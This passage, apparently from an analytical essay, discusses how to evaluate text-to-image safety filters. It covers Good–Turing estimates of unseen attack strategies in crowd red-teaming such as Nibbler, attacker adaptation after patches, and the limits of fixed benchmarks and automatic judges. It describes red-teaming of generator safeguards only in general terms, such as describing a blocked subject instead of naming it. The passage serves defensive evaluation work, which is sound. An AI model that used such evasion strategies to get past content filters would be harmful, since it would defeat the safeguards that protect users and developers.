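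The estimate could be useful after a patch. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if a testing campaign has exposed no errors, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. Likewise, if a patch blocks every strategy seen so far, the next submission can succeed only by using a new one.

The estimate assumes that submissions are independent and that the probability of each strategy stays fixed. It also requires people to agree on which strategy each submission uses. If the sorter labels every submission "trickery", no strategy will appear only once and the estimated chance of a surprise will be zero. Even when the assumptions hold, the estimate is imprecise. Its mean squared error is less than 1/n for n submissions, so 500 submissions guarantee only that the typical error is below 4.5 percentage points. The real error in this example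 is probably smaller.

The independence assumption fails when participants copy one another or when one enthusiast sends in hundreds of prompts, as happened in Nibbler. The larger problem is that attackers adapt. If the developer blocks descriptions of the bird, the people behind those 450 submissions will try something else. Even if they spread out over the other strategies in the same proportions as everybody else, the estimated chance that the next submission uses a new strategy rises tenfold, to 5 / 50, or 10%.

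Attackers also learn from near misses, so their chance of finding something new can rise as they work. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) examines this effect in programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of inputs and using the results to choose the next ones, and finds that the standard estimates put the remaining risk far too low. An engineer who trusted them might stop testing when reaching an acceptable risk would take a campaign orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposes estimates that correct for this, but people who attack image generators can change their approach in ways that a testing program can't. A developer should therefore treat a low Good–Turing estimate as describing what the crowd was doing before the patch.

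### What fixed benchmarks do well

A fixed benchmark can't answer most of these questions about new attacks, but it is the best tool for some others, most obviously how versions of a model compare. Wu and colleagues gave every version of Stable Diffusion the same prompts, so easier prompts can't explain the fall in unsafe pictures.

Results on a fixed benchmark can be compared only if everything else about the test stays the same. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026), for example, describes a test that requires exactly ten pictures for each of 4,703 I2P prompts and stops if any are missing. The test gives both the share of all pictures that are unsafe and the share of prompts with at least one unsafe picture in ten, so readers can compare the result with studies that use either measure.

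Fixed sets are also good at catching old faults that come back. A new prompt-rewriting model, for example, might start turning a request for a stout seabird back into a request for a penguin. Testers probably wouldn't attack that weakness again, because they believe it is fixed. If the developer runs all the old prompts before each release, the fault will show up.

Fixed benchmarks also take little human work to rerun. Once somebody has written the prompts, a computer can run them and judge the images overnight, while Nibbler's raters needed more than 630 hours to check one round. A company can therefore run a fixed set after every small change, but it couldn't organise a crowd that often.

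If an old attack starts working again, the developer has something to repair. But the developer learns very little about new attacks from seeing every old one fail.

### How they lose value

Once a benchmark is public, its prompts can end up in the training data of the filters it is supposed to test. Nibbler's prompts are on a public website, and a developer could train on them in good faith to improve a filter. The filter's score on Nibbler would then measure how well it handles known attacks. Keeping a benchmark secret avoids this problem but prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts are good.

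Some prompts in a benchmark may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities that the earlier language-model study had treated as harmful. Only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules, and two were clearly fine. A generator that answers harmless prompts sensibly gets a bad score, and a patch that blocks them would raise the score while making the generator worse.

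A fixed benchmark should also become less representative as attacks change. *JailbreaksOverTime* found that a filter for language models eventually becomes ineffective for this reason if nobody updates it. The change was fairly slow in that study, so an old set of prompts won't become useless in a month, but a single popular new trick could make it misleading much sooner.

The choice of automatic judge can distort a test's results as much as the choice of prompts. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 400 generated pictures. OpenAI's Moderation API agreed with people on 89.2% of them, a checker called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and Stable Diffusion's own safety checker on 59.0%. Yet Wu and colleagues chose the Stable Diffusion checker after making their own comparison with human labels, so a judge that does well on one collection of pictures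 may do badly on another.

Using the same judge for both versions doesn't solve this, because a patch changes the pictures, which can change how often the judge misses failures or flags acceptable outputs. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. The judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable outputs, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. A developer could easily mistake the lower measured rate for a successful patch.

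The NudeNet detector can make a patch look worse or better than it is. *ASCG* reports that NudeNet sometimes flags swimwear and sports clothes as unsafe, so a patch that correctly dresses people in swimsuits may seem to have failed. A patch that ruins the picture may still be counted as a success.

The choice of judge can change which defence appears best. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes scoring the same pictures with older detectors and with a newer model that can interpret both images and text. It cautions that a difference in rankings doesn't show which judge is right about a particular picture. A developer who saves the pictures, where the law allows, can score both versions again when a better judge appears.

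### Combining fixed and changing tests

Quaye and colleagues call Nibbler's dataset of prompts "insufficient for safety benchmarking on its own" and suggest adding other datasets, including prompts that real users have written. They also advise developers to have people check at least some of the pictures, use several automatic judges and reassess the results as judges improve. They warn against using the dataset to rank generators, which companies could have changed during the contest.

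Their alternative is to keep collecting new prompts, but they admit that a changing test isn't fully reproducible. If a generator scores 5% in March and 8% in September, the generator may have got worse, or the September testers may have been better.

Testing the March version against the September attacks would settle much of this. If it scores 12%, the September attacks were harder and the newer version is an improvement. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it retested ChatGPT Images 2.0 alongside the 2.5 models. Outsiders often can't make it, because companies withdraw old versions and rarely announce small changes to their filters.

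A developer can keep a fixed test set for comparing versions and collect new attacks for each major patch. After using the new attacks as a held-out test, the developer can add them to the fixed set to check whether the faults they exposed return in later versions.
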